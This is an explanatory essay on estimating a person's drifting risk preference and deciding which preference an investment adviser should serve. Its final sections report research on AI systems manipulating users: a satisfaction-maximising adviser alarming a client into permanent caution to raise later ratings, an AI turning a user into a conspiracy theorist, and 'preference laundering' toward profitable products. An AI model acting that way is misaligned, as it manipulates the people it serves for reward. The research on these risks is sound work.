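A pooled probability can also be adequate for predicting a single choice. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, imagine two equally common types of people. One type picks the first option 90% of the time, and the other type picks it 10% of the time. For a person of unknown type, the right forecast is 50%, which is also the forecast of a model that ignores the difference. But someone who picked the first option once will pick it again with a probability of 82%, so the simpler model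 does much worse once an earlier choice is known. The same arithmetic applies to one investor with two moods, as long as each mood lasts for several decisions.

Hess and van Cranenburgh also tested this on real choices, with a median of 23 per person. A model that let tastes differ between people fitted those choices far better than one that gave everyone the same tastes. But it predicted new people's choices less well, assigning an average probability of 0.739 to the options they chose, compared with 0.778 for the simpler model. The flexible model did better when it could use a person's own earlier choices, which an adviser usually has. It allows tastes to differ between people but not to change within one person, so the study is only indirect evidence about a changing preference.

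Treating a parameter as constant often does little harm if it changes only slightly. *Analysis of survival data with non-proportional hazards* (2020) notes that the Cox model tends to be robust to small departures from a constant effect, although they may be statistically significant in a large sample. A significant test result is therefore not enough reason for an adviser to abandon a constant λ. The adviser also needs to know whether the change is large enough to alter a recommendation.

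On the menu above, E is the best choice for any λ between about 0.67 and 0.92. If a client's λ moved between 0.7 and 0.9, a pooled estimate would still correctly rank E first. A smaller move, from 0.6 to 0.7, would change the client's first choice from D to E.

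## Estimating a preference that is allowed to move

An analyst who lets λ move has to decide how much of the record to use. A few recent decisions give a noisy estimate, while a long history includes decisions that reflect an outdated preference. Suppose λ takes a random step with variance q between decisions, and each decision measures it with error variance s². If the analyst averages the last n measurements to estimate the current λ, the expected squared error is about

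s²/n + qn/3

The first term is measurement error, which shrinks as the window grows. The second is the error from drift, which grows because older measurements are more steps away from the present. The total is smallest at

n = √(3s²/q)

In the earlier choice between two stocks with a variance gap of 1, a decision has an error variance of 1/0.25 = 4 when the person is equally likely to pick either stock. If λ typically moves by 0.1 per decision, so that q = 0.01, the best window is about 35 decisions:

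| Decisions used | Measurement error | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.033 | 0.433 |
| 23 | 0.174 | 0.077 | 0.251 |
| 35 | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.231 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.333 | 0.373 |
| 500 | 0.008 | 1.667 | 1.675 |

Using 500 decisions gives about seven times the squared error of using 35. But a record of 23 decisions is too short for its oldest entries to add much error, so the analyst should keep all of it. Even the best window leaves a typical error of √0.231, or 0.48, which is about the difference between the calm and turbulent values of λ in the earlier example.

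The best window also depends on how often a person decides. If λ drifts with calendar time, someone who trades four times as often has a quarter of the drift between decisions, so their best window contains twice as many decisions but covers half as much time.

### Testing for a change

The simplest test of constancy fits one λ to the whole record, then a separate λ to each half, and compares the log-likelihoods. The separate fits can't have a lower total, because both could use the pooled value. Twice the gain in log-likelihood is the likelihood-ratio statistic. If λ was constant, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of long records. If γ may also differ between halves, the 5% threshold is 5.99.

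This test can easily miss a change in a short record. With 12 decisions in each half and an error variance of 4, the estimated change in λ has a standard error of √(4/12 + 4/12) = 0.82, so the test would detect a true change of 1 only about 23% of the time. With 100 decisions in each half, it would detect that change about 94% of the time.

Splitting the record in the middle works badly if the change came early or late. The analyst can instead try every possible date and keep the largest statistic, but trying more dates makes a high value more likely by chance. If the search covers the middle 70% of the record, the threshold for one parameter rises from 3.84 to about 8.9. These thresholds assume long records. For a short one, the analyst can simulate choices from the pooled λ on the same menus and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one.

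All these tests rely on the logit formula. A test by the economist Sydney Afriat, which Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out, assumes only that people prefer more to less. It checks whether any single utility function could explain all of a person's purchases. Suppose an investor spends $100 a day on two claims, one paying $3 if the market rises and the other $3 if it falls:

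| | Price of rise claim | Price of fall claim | Rise claims bought | Fall claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 20 | 40 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 40 | 20 |

On each day, she could have bought the other day's purchase for only $80. She therefore preferred Monday's purchase on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday, and no constant utility function fits both choices. The test can't show whether her taste or her forecast changed.

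Afriat's test can also miss a very large change in risk aversion. Suppose the same investor thinks a rise and a fall are equally likely. On Monday she buys 50 rise claims and 25 fall claims, as someone with a θ of 1 would. By Tuesday she has become extremely risk averse and buys 33.3 of each, which guarantees her $100. Monday's purchase would have cost $125 on Tuesday, more than she could afford, so her choice on Tuesday doesn't show that she preferred it to Monday's. A single utility function can therefore explain both days.

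### Whether recent decisions predict better

Another test is to fit λ separately to the latest 50 decisions and to 50 older ones, then compare how well each estimate predicts the next few choices. If λ was constant, both should predict about equally well. The two samples must be the same size because a larger sample would have an advantage unrelated to its age.

Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, compared the predictive value of recent and older history, using home sensor records of movement, sleep and medication that covered up to 2.7 years. For people living alone, they used 20 days of history to predict the next five days and measured how much that history added to knowing the person's usual behaviour. Twenty days from random earlier periods added 87% less than the latest 20 days, and the earliest 20 days added 98% less.

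A model could tell whose record it was about 63% of the time, and its accuracy hardly changed when the data were 180 days older. A long record can therefore reliably identify someone while containing little information about their current state. Mahmood and colleagues also found that when they trained models to treat widely separated periods of one person's record as equivalent, the models lost over 90% of the information about the person's changing state. Requiring the models to tell periods of the same person's life apart restored information they had lost as records grew longer, without discarding any history.

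These results don't show how fast λ moves, because the study contained no choices about risk. *WASP* (2026), a paper on language models that adapt to individual users, measured a similar change in writing. It tested how much samples of a person's earlier writing helped a model predict their later writing, compared with a sample from someone else. The person's oldest writing helped about half as much as their most recent writing in one dataset, but only 7% as much in another. Because the rate can differ this much, an analyst has to measure it directly for investment decisions. Even then, recent choices might predict better because the investor's forecasts and job have stayed the same since, not because λ moved.

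### Updating after each portfolio

Yu and colleagues estimate risk tolerance, r, which is 1 divided by the risk aversion θ in the earlier portfolio rule. After each new portfolio, their algorithm chooses the r that minimises

½(r − previous r)² + (w/√t) × (distance between the observed portfolio and the best portfolio for r)²

Here t is the number of portfolios so far, and w is a constant that the analyst sets. The first term keeps the estimate close to its previous value, and the second moves it towards the r that would explain the new portfolio.

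For the stock fund described earlier, with an expected excess return of 6 points and a variance of 0.04, the best share is 1.5r. The new estimate is then a weighted average of the previous estimate and the r implied by the new portfolio. The r implied by the t-th portfolio gets a weight of 4.5w / (√t + 4.5w). With w = 1, the weight is 69% for the fourth portfolio, 31% for the hundredth and 4% for the ten-thousandth. This suits a preference that settles down, but the estimate adjusts slowly if the preference changes late in a long record.

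A larger w makes the estimate respond faster but averages out less noise. Yu and colleagues tried values from 100 to 10,000 and chose among them by how well the algorithm recovered known risk tolerances from error-free portfolios. That test doesn't penalise an estimate for following noise. With the stock fund and w = 100, even the hundredth portfolio would get 98% of the weight, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the latest portfolio.

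They applied the method to seven mutual funds rather than to individual investors, and produced 24 quarterly estimates for each fund, covering 2015 to 2020. Ranking the funds by their average estimates gave much the same order as ranking them by beta, a standard measure of how strongly a fund moves with the market. This is evidence for the estimated differences between funds, but not for the estimated changes over time.

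Two of the funds track the S&P 500 index, so their holdings follow the index regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. Their estimated risk tolerance still ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 (a θ between 5 and 2). Changes in the estimated returns and variances can therefore look like changes in preference. Yu and colleagues also tested portfolios that software rebalanced daily towards a fixed target return. The estimated risk tolerance of several of these portfolios swung sharply around March 2020, although their targets hadn't changed.

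### Forgetting old decisions gradually

Exponential forgetting gives each decision a fixed fraction, f, of the weight of the one after it. In Conv-FinRe's loss, the analyst would multiply the log-probability of a choice made k decisions ago by f to the power k. With s² = 4 and q = 0.01, the best f is about 0.95, so a decision's weight halves every 14 decisions. The expected squared error is 0.195, about 16% lower than with the best window.

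When f is 0.95, the total weight never exceeds that of about 20 fully weighted decisions, so a penalty like Conv-FinRe's keeps pulling the estimate of λ towards zero however long the record becomes.

Exponential forgetting assumes that preferences always move at the same rate. After a sudden jump, half of the error in the estimate remains after 14 decisions. If λ then stays constant for years, the method keeps discarding useful evidence. It also gives little weight to earlier crises, because a choice made 100 decisions ago has less than 1% of the latest one's weight.

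Krishnamurthy analysed a related method for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. His algorithm observes noisy measurements of the reward's slope rather than choices, and it gives new data a constant weight because the reward jumps between several values. What the algorithm learns depends on how often the jumps come:

- If jumps are rare compared with the speed of learning, the algorithm has time to learn each reward as if it were constant.
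- If jumps and learning happen at similar speeds, the estimate keeps moving as the reward switches.
- If jumps are much more frequent, the algorithm learns an average of the rewards, weighted by how often each applies.

An analyst who doesn't know how fast a preference moves can run several versions of the estimator with different learning rates. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) combines such versions by giving more weight to those that have performed well so far. By the paper's formula, six versions are enough for a record of 500 decisions.

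### State-space models

A state-space model has one equation for how λ moves and another for how decisions depend on it. In the simplest version, λ takes random steps and each decision gives a noisy measurement of it. The analyst keeps both an estimate of λ and a variance, P, for the uncertainty about it. A standard procedure, the Kalman filter, updates them after each decision:

1. The new measurement gets a weight of P / (P + s²), and the previous estimate gets the rest.
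2. P falls to P × (1 − weight), because the decision provided information.
3. P rises by q before the next decision, because λ may have moved.

If P starts at 1, with s² = 4 and q = 0.01, the first decision gets a weight of 20% and the second 17%. The weight eventually settles at about 5%, as in exponential forgetting with an f of 0.95. The two methods differ when there are gaps in the record. If λ takes a step every trading day and the investor makes no decisions for 100 days, P rises by 1 and the next decision gets a weight of 23%. Real choices are not numerical measurements, so a logit version needs an approximation, but it works in a similar way.

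Analysts can also use later decisions to improve their estimates of earlier values, which is called smoothing. In the running example, this roughly halves the expected squared error in the middle of a long record. Smoothing is useful for studying how someone changed, but it can't help with advice about the next decision.

The main weakness is that the analyst has to estimate q as well. In a short record, the best-fitting q is often zero even when λ moves, so the model gives a constant estimate of λ. A model that assumes normally distributed steps also treats a large jump as extremely unlikely, so it spreads the jump over many decisions.

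Cha and colleagues propose a similar estimator for portfolios. It gives each decision its own θ and minimises the squared distances between the observed and optimal portfolios, plus a weighted penalty on the squared changes in θ between consecutive decisions. An infinite weight makes θ constant, and a weight of zero fits each portfolio separately. If the analyst could measure θ directly, and both the changes in θ and the measurement errors were normally distributed, the best weight would be s²/q, or 400 with the numbers used here.

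Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, tested a constant estimate, a separate estimate for each period, and one that links neighbouring periods. The data came from two simulated allocation problems, one about sharing several resources and the other about dispatching power through a network. The true priorities drifted and then changed suddenly. The table gives the results for the resource problem, followed by those for the network problem:

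| Estimator | Average error | Total cost of worse decisions | Estimated movement ÷ true movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.78; 3.17 | 2,480; 3,447 | 0; 0 |
| Separate for each period | 1.30; 3.08 | 1,917; 2,998 | 58; 95 |
| Linked over time | 1.32; 2.51 | 1,215; 2,503 | 0.96; 0.64 |

In the resource problem, the separate estimates were as accurate on average as the linked ones, but they moved 58 times as much as the true priorities. An adviser who used them would keep changing a client's portfolio in response to noise. The linked estimator recovered slowly from large shocks. After the largest shock tested, it took about 146 periods to recover in the resource problem and didn't recover within 200 in the network problem.

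### Switching between a few values

A regime-switching model gives λ a small number of possible values and a probability of moving between them. After each choice, the analyst updates the probability that each value currently applies. Take the earlier investor who picks the riskier of two stocks 73% of the time when her λ is 0 and 12% of the time when it is 3. Suppose she switches between the two values with a probability of 5% per decision, and the analyst initially gives her a 5% chance of being in the cautious state. If she then picks the calmer stock several times in a row, that probability rises quickly:

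| Calmer choices in a row | Probability that λ is 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 88% |

This is much faster than exponential forgetting, because the analyst already knows both values and only has to work out which one applies. If the values were 0.5 and 1.0 instead, each calmer choice would be weaker evidence. Starting from a 5% probability of the higher value and ignoring further switches, the analyst would need 11 such choices in a row to consider that value more likely. Market volatility could help the analyst identify the regime sooner, but only if the investor's preference follows the market.

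Unlike exponential forgetting, the model can use evidence from an earlier crisis, but it assumes that the preference returns to its earlier values. It would not fit the people near Tirana, whose caution grew with each earthquake. A record with only one crisis also contains few decisions for estimating the preference during a crisis.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning make similar assumptions when a reward changes. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews methods that divide one record into segments with different goals, such as when doctors adjust their priorities because a patient's condition has changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) fits a separate reward to each segment of a game of Snake. Short segments let the analyst follow changes quickly but leave little data for each fit.

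If the reward can change at any time, many sequences of rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows them down by preferring sequences with few switches, or by assuming that all the rewards depend on the same few features. An analyst could similarly assume that an investor always cares about return, variance and drawdown, and that only λ and γ change. The paper's tests used simple grid worlds, so they don't show whether investors' preferences switch rarely.

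Behaviour can also change because a person is still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this case and notes that earlier models of imperfect human choice assumed a fixed way of behaving. A new investor, for example, may take time to discover which stocks suit her. A model with a moving λ could wrongly treat her improvement as a change of taste.

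### A stable trait and a passing state

Another model divides λ into a stable trait and a temporary state that fades. Suppose an investor's trait is 0.5, a market fall has raised her λ to 0.9, and the extra 0.4 shrinks by 10% each week. Without further shocks, her expected λ is 0.86 after one week, 0.64 after ten weeks and 0.50 after a year. A random-walk model would predict 0.9 at all three dates.

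Schildberg-Hörisch's account of risk preferences has much the same structure, and so does the curve that Bagaïni and colleagues fitted to retest correlations. Surveys can therefore provide starting values when an investor's own record is short.

The model fails if the trait itself changes. If the investor retires and becomes permanently more cautious, the model will keep predicting a return to 0.5. The passing state can also outlast a short record. If 90% of a disturbance carries over each week, half of it remains after six and a half weeks, which is longer than the Conv-FinRe experiment lasted. A participant who was unusually nervous throughout the experiment would look like someone with a high trait level.

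### Static regret and the cost of drift

Researchers often judge these methods by regret, the extra total loss from acting on the estimates instead of following a benchmark. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) distinguishes static regret, which uses the best single choice as the benchmark, from dynamic regret, which allows the benchmark to change. Tracking is harder when the benchmark has a long path, meaning that its moves add up to a large distance. If λ goes from 0.5 to 1.0 and back ten times, the path length is 10, although λ ends where it started.

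Cha and colleagues state that the dynamic regret of their estimator is at most

C₁√T + C₂D

where T is the number of decisions, D limits the path length of θ, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first part is the cost of learning a preference that doesn't move. Its average per decision falls as the record grows. The second part is the cost of drift. If θ jumps once, its average also falls, but if θ moves by 0.1 at every decision, D equals 0.1T and the average cost of drift stays the same.

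The brief proof counts the cost of each change in θ only once. In practice, an outdated estimate leads to worse decisions until it catches up, and Cha and colleagues don't establish how long this takes. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for convex losses in general, no method can guarantee regret below the order of √(T(1 + P)), where P is the path length. Cha's paper on drift and shocks gives a weaker guarantee, √T(1 + P). The table compares the three formulas for 10,000 decisions, with all constants set to 1:

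| Path length | √T + P | √(T(1 + P)) | √T(1 + P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 101 | 141 | 200 |
| 10 | 110 | 332 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,005 | 10,100 |

All three agree when the preference is constant. As the path grows, the bound from Cha and colleagues falls well below what is possible for convex losses in general. Better guarantees exist for more restricted kinds of loss, but Cha and colleagues don't show that their loss is one of these. Splitting the loss into a part from learning and a part from drift is a helpful way to think about the problem, but the formula does not reliably estimate how much loss drift adds.

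The simulations kept each investor's preferences fixed, so they didn't test how well the method tracks changing preferences. Even with fixed preferences, the estimates of risk aversion were too high by 4.3 on average, when the true values ranged from 1 to 10. In the main simulation, the 95% intervals never contained the true value. Better tracking would not help much if the estimator cannot recover a fixed preference.

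### Preference drift in language-model personalisation

Developers of language models face the same problem when they adapt a model to one user over many conversations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current approaches treat personalisation as static, and lists how to separate passing preferences from lasting ones as an open question. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 histories of users' interest in categories of content. In 77% of them, users kept returning to the category, while in 13% their interest faded. But these figures measure attention, and an investor can follow the stock market closely while becoming less willing to risk money in it.

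Most tests of adaptation use artificial changes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained a model on users' responses to its earlier answers. When the users' preference changed, the model unlearned the old preference and adjusted to the new one. In another test, it learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones, but it had 500 interactions for each, and few investors make that many decisions before their circumstances change.

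*PREFER* (2026) simulated a user whose interest gradually shifted from one aspect of product reviews to another. Both methods tested lagged behind the change, and the one that chose more randomly which evidence to show recovered better. A system that keeps showing what a user used to like gets little feedback on anything else. An adviser who recommends only low-volatility stocks to a once-cautious client could take a long time to notice that she has become bolder.

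Other evidence, such as a life event, can reveal a change in preferences before a person's choices do. In *HorizonBench* (2026), events in a simulated user's life imply new preferences that the user has not yet stated. The tested models' errors fit earlier findings that models favour older evidence over newer. An adviser who hears that a client has had a child could ask about risk at once instead of waiting for dozens of trades to show a change.

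*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also simulates users whose preferences change, with or without their saying so. About 10% of the users never change, so one can measure how often a system reports a change that didn't happen. The index funds that Yu and colleagues studied could serve a similar purpose for portfolio methods, since any change in a fund's estimated risk preference is a false alarm.

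## Which preference an adviser should follow

An adviser who could perfectly track how a client's risk preference changes would still have to decide which version of it to act on. Suppose Ruth has kept three quarters of her savings in a stock fund for twelve years. The market crashes, and she asks her adviser to sell everything. Her job is secure, she won't need the money for ten years, and her forecast for stocks hasn't changed.

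Higher risk aversion, θ, cannot fully explain her request. Under the portfolio rule from the earlier examples, anyone who expects stocks to beat the safe account holds at least a little stock, however large θ is. A higher drawdown sensitivity, γ, can explain it. Halving a holding cuts the portfolio's variance to a quarter but its drawdown only to about half, so a penalty on drawdown can outweigh the expected return on even a small holding. If Ruth expects 6 points more from the fund than from the safe account, a variance of 0.04 and a maximum drawdown of 20%, and her θ is 2, her best share in stocks is

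share = (0.06 − 0.20γ) / (2 × 0.04)

She wants 75% in stocks when γ is 0 and none once it reaches 0.3. In the crash γ has risen to 0.4, so she wants no stocks then.

An adviser who only had to predict Ruth's next choice would say she will sell. But her later choices can't show whether selling serves her, because later regret might be just another change of mind. Mathematics can't answer that question either, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their main example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants more conspiracy content. Most people would object to this influence, but it can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers.

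### Following the long-run average

Twelve years of decisions cover many moods, while Ruth's request comes from one frightening week. She may also be wrong about how long the fear will last. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, present evidence that people exaggerate how closely their future preferences will resemble their current ones. In the simplest version of their model,

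predicted utility = (1 − α) × true future utility + α × utility under current tastes

where α runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 1, for someone who expects no change at all. Suppose Ruth's α is 0.5 and her γ will return to 0 within a year. She now predicts a γ of 0.2, so she thinks she will want 25% in stocks next year, when she will really want 75%.

The same bias weakens the case for following her calm record. When Ruth was calm, she would also have predicted a γ of 0.2 in a crash. She therefore accepted the 75% holding expecting to keep some stock through a crash, but a crash makes her want to sell everything. If she made this mistake every year, averaging twelve years of choices won't remove it.

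The average may also imply an allocation Ruth never wanted. If γ was 0 in nine tenths of her decisions, when she wanted 75% in stocks, and 0.4 in the rest, when she wanted none, its average is 0.04, which implies 65%.

A wish also doesn't carry more weight just because it has lasted longer. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest and now wants to study physics. A band and a university both offer her a place on the same day. Few people would tell her to join the band just because she had wanted that for longer.

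Pettigrew offers a better argument for averaging. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The current self is the chief executive, who decides using current beliefs but values each outcome by a weighted average of all the selves' utilities. A self gets more weight if it is closely connected to the current one through shared values, memories and beliefs, or through sacrifices one made for the other.

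This average includes future selves whose choices haven't been recorded yet, and its weights don't depend on how often Ruth traded. If her frightened self and the calm self she expects to become get equal weight, the combined γ is 0.2 and she should hold 25% in stocks. If the calm self gets three quarters of the weight, she should hold 50%. Neither self wants either portfolio, but the adviser can defend them as a fair compromise, whereas a pooled estimate is meant to describe what the client wants.

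The calculation assumes that one self's utility can be compared with another's, a problem to which Pettigrew devotes a chapter. It also goes further than he does by combining selves whose attitudes to risk differ. His book assumes that people are neutral towards risk once outcomes are measured in utility. He suggests that a weighted average might also work when attitudes to risk differ, but he is unsure and leaves the question for later.

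### Following the current wish

The simplest argument for selling is that the money belongs to Ruth and she wants to sell. She also now knows how a crash feels, which she had to imagine when she made her earlier choices.

An adviser who keeps to the old preference can also trap a client in it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant always refuses, Alice can never change her mind, even for good reasons.

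If an adviser always follows a client's current wishes, she cannot rely on it to protect her from a temptation she foresees. Ruth, for example, might ask her adviser in a calm year to make her wait a week before selling everything. If she later wanted to sell immediately, the adviser would have to let her.

Ruth also bears the cost of the decision later, when her preferences may have changed. If her savings are worth $400,000 and she takes two years to buy back in, she gives up an expected return of $18,000 a year (0.75 × 0.06 × $400,000). That would be a reasonable price if she stayed this afraid for two years, but a high one if the fear passed in a month. Software can also make the mistake of assuming that current preferences will last. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that personalised assistants aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer and so fail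 to account for changes in the user.

### Following what she would endorse on reflection

In a third approach, the adviser asks what Ruth would want if she had time to think, had good information and made no errors of reasoning, without automatically favouring her old preference or her new one. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for "nudges", changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. According to *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022), their test counts a nudge as legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards under those ideal conditions. The person has to approve of the nudge itself as well as the resulting choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

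This approach is attractive mainly because it separates a real change of mind from a moment of panic. Its main difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as an error. Pettigrew gives the example of nudging a worker to raise her pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month. If she prefers the lower amount because she cares little about her retired self, the nudge passes the test only if caring so little is irrational, and theorists disagree about that. Ruth's dread of drawdown raises the same problem, because the test's result depends on how the adviser classifies it. If he treats it as an error, the ideal Ruth keeps 75% in stocks, and if he treats it as a preference, she sells.

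Advice can also cause a person to approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges a contentedly childless person into adopting. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, but only because it changed what the parent values. Similarly, Ruth might sell and be glad because she grew used to safety, or hold on and be glad because she regained her nerve. Pettigrew argues that requiring approval both before and after the nudge doesn't solve the problem.

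In his book, he recommends comparing how much each later self would value the life it actually has. By this standard alone, holding is better. A calm Ruth with 75% in stocks scores 0.0225 (an expected extra return of 0.045 minus a variance penalty of 0.0225), while a frightened Ruth with no stocks scores zero. But the same comparison would favour making any client bolder, because bold people value the extra return more. In his full account, the current self's values also count.

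Choices alone are poor evidence of what someone would endorse. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each participant completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons within two weeks. When a comparison was repeated, participants changed their answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the case.

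Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should ignore a change caused by tiredness but follow one that reflects what the person has worked out. They found that even repeated choices couldn't show which had happened, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons. The study is about moral choices by members of the public, but an adviser who sees only Ruth's order to sell has the same problem.

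Asking Ruth is better than guessing, though the wording of the question can influence her answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Similarly, an adviser who asks Ruth whether she can bear to lose another $50,000 may get a different answer from one who asks whether she could live on the $350,000 that would remain. The adviser should ask both ways, and again a few days later.

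### Investing for a future risk aversion

Ruth could also have planned for a change before it happened. *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty* (De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues, 2025) models an investor who knows her current risk aversion and expects it to change randomly until a fixed date, when she will use the money. She will judge her final wealth by the risk aversion she has then.

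Utilities based on different levels of risk aversion are not directly comparable, so the model converts them into money in two steps:

1. For each possible future level of risk aversion, it finds the certain sum that would be as good as the uncertain final wealth.
2. It averages the logarithms of these sums, weighted by how likely each level is.

A plan that is best by this measure today may no longer be best next year. The researchers therefore look for an equilibrium, a strategy that the investor would never gain by briefly abandoning at any point, given that she follows it afterwards. Her share in stocks is then

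share = expected return above the safe rate / (variance × expected θ at the final date) + hedging term

The first part is the ordinary portfolio rule with future risk aversion in place of today's. In the paper's numerical example, stocks return 5 points more than the safe rate with a variance of 0.04. The table shows the results for someone whose θ is 2 today, with 40 years to go:

| Expected change in θ | Expected θ at the final date | Share in stocks today |
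|---|---|---|
| Rises by about 2% a year | 4.6 | 27% |
| None | 2 | 62.5% |
| Falls by about 2% a year | 0.9 | 135% |

Someone who expects to become more cautious should therefore invest cautiously now, and someone who expects to become bolder should borrow to invest. If θ rises as expected, the share stays at about 27%. If θ is still 2 with five years left, the share is 56%, because the investor has less time to become cautious.

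The hedging term matters only when changes in risk aversion are correlated with stock returns, as they would be for someone who becomes frightened in crashes. In these examples, the term makes almost no difference when risk aversion rises, and it adds at most 8 percentage points to the 135% when risk aversion falls.

Under the formula, Ruth's share in stocks depends on how long her fear will last. In the numerical example, every change in θ is lasting, so a crash that doubled her θ would also double the θ she should expect at the final date and halve her share in stocks. The general version of the model allows for a preference that returns to its usual level. If her fear will fade well before she needs the money, her expected θ at the final date hardly changes, so her portfolio should hardly change either.

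The model counts only final wealth, so it leaves out years of worry along the way. It also assumes that the investor knows how her preferences are likely to change, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that people misjudge this. An investor who suspects she will sell at the bottom may do better with a smaller holding that she can keep through a crash.

### Scoring advice against a fixed target

Conv-FinRe's utility score in effect uses the long-run average preference as its target. Wang and colleagues labelled two models "Behavioral Overfitters" because the models scored worse when they could see the earlier conversation.

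The score can't show whether those models were following noise or a real change. Suppose two participants both choose Tesla for twelve steps and Procter & Gamble for the next eleven. One has a constant, moderate preference and the pattern is chance, while the other really became cautious. The fitted values are the same for both. A model that starts recommending calmer stocks near the end moves away from the target in both cases:

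| Late in the record, the model | If the preference was constant | If the preference changed | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the whole-record ranking | Good advice | Outdated advice | High in both cases |
| Follows the recent choices | Bad advice | Good advice | Lower in both cases |

A model therefore scores higher on the benchmark if it ignores a real change of preference. The same problem affects the models that Wang and colleagues praise as "Adaptive Advisors" because their scores rose as the history got longer. Each of them may have learned a stable preference or averaged over a changing one.

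Hit rates could help to separate the explanations. If past deviations were independent noise, using them would not improve a model's predictions of the next choice. The two "overfitters" had the highest hit rates of the seven models, which suggests that they captured a real pattern in how participants chose. The pattern might only have been habit, such as buying the same stock again. Comparing hit rates with and without the history would show whether the history improved the predictions. Asking participants during the experiment whether their attitude had changed would help to distinguish habit from preference.

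### Advisers that change the preference they estimate

So far, Ruth's preference has changed for reasons outside the adviser's control. But an adviser who talks to her every week can also change it. Carroll and colleagues study this by extending the standard model of sequential decisions so that a system's actions affect both the world and how the person evaluates it.

Suppose a firm trains an automated adviser to maximise Ruth's satisfaction ratings. Ruth is bold and gives an average rating of 5 each quarter, but she would give 7 if she were cautious, because a steadier portfolio brings fewer unpleasant surprises. Alarming messages would make her permanently cautious, but she would give a rating of 0 in the quarter when they arrived. Over three quarters, her ratings total 15 if the adviser leaves her alone and 14 if it alarms her. Over four quarters, the totals are 20 and 21, so alarming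 her becomes the better way to maximise her ratings.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a system can permanently switch a person to preferences that yield a higher average reward, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will make the switch once it plans far enough ahead. Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some kinds of influence raise satisfaction immediately and do harm later. Clickbait is one example, and an adviser's exciting stock tips could be another.

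They then compare eight rules for whose evaluation should count. The table applies them to Ruth:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Ruth's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Ruth's at the end | Gives even more freedom to manipulate her, since earlier objections don't count |
| Ruth's at the start | Can lock in her first answers |
| Those she would have had without the adviser | Gives up on helping her to improve her judgement, and can still lead to influence |
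| Ruth's at each moment, if the adviser leaves her preferences unaffected | May leave the adviser little he can do |
| Ruth's now, with no planning ahead | Allows influence that works immediately, and makes for less capable advice |
| A single "correct" one | Someone has to choose it |
| Every one she could come to have, all of which must find the advice at least as good as none | May permit only doing nothing |

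The last rule, one of the researchers' own proposals, can be very restrictive. If Ruth would sell everything without an adviser, her frightened self prefers that to every other portfolio. The rule therefore forbids any advice that would lead her to keep some stock, even if her calm self would be grateful for it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

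Commercial interests add to the risk. The 2026 paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards what is profitable and then appears to serve them. A firm that earns higher fees on risky funds could make its clients bolder and then cite their recent choices as proof that the funds suited them.

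Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should regulate how systems influence people's preferences over time, and that any changes should be ones people endorse on reflection and were not manipulated into. To apply this to Ruth, a firm would need to know how her preference would have changed without its messages. It could estimate the average effect of a new kind of message by sending it to a random half of its clients and comparing how the two groups' answers about risk changed.

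### What the suitability rules require

Regulators require firms to know a client's attitude to risk, but they don't settle which attitude should count if it changes over time. Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's investment services directive, requires advisers to ask about a client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. The directive's implementing regulation requires firms that have a continuing relationship with a client to have procedures for keeping this information up to date. Firms that provide periodic suitability assessments must review suitability at least once a year.

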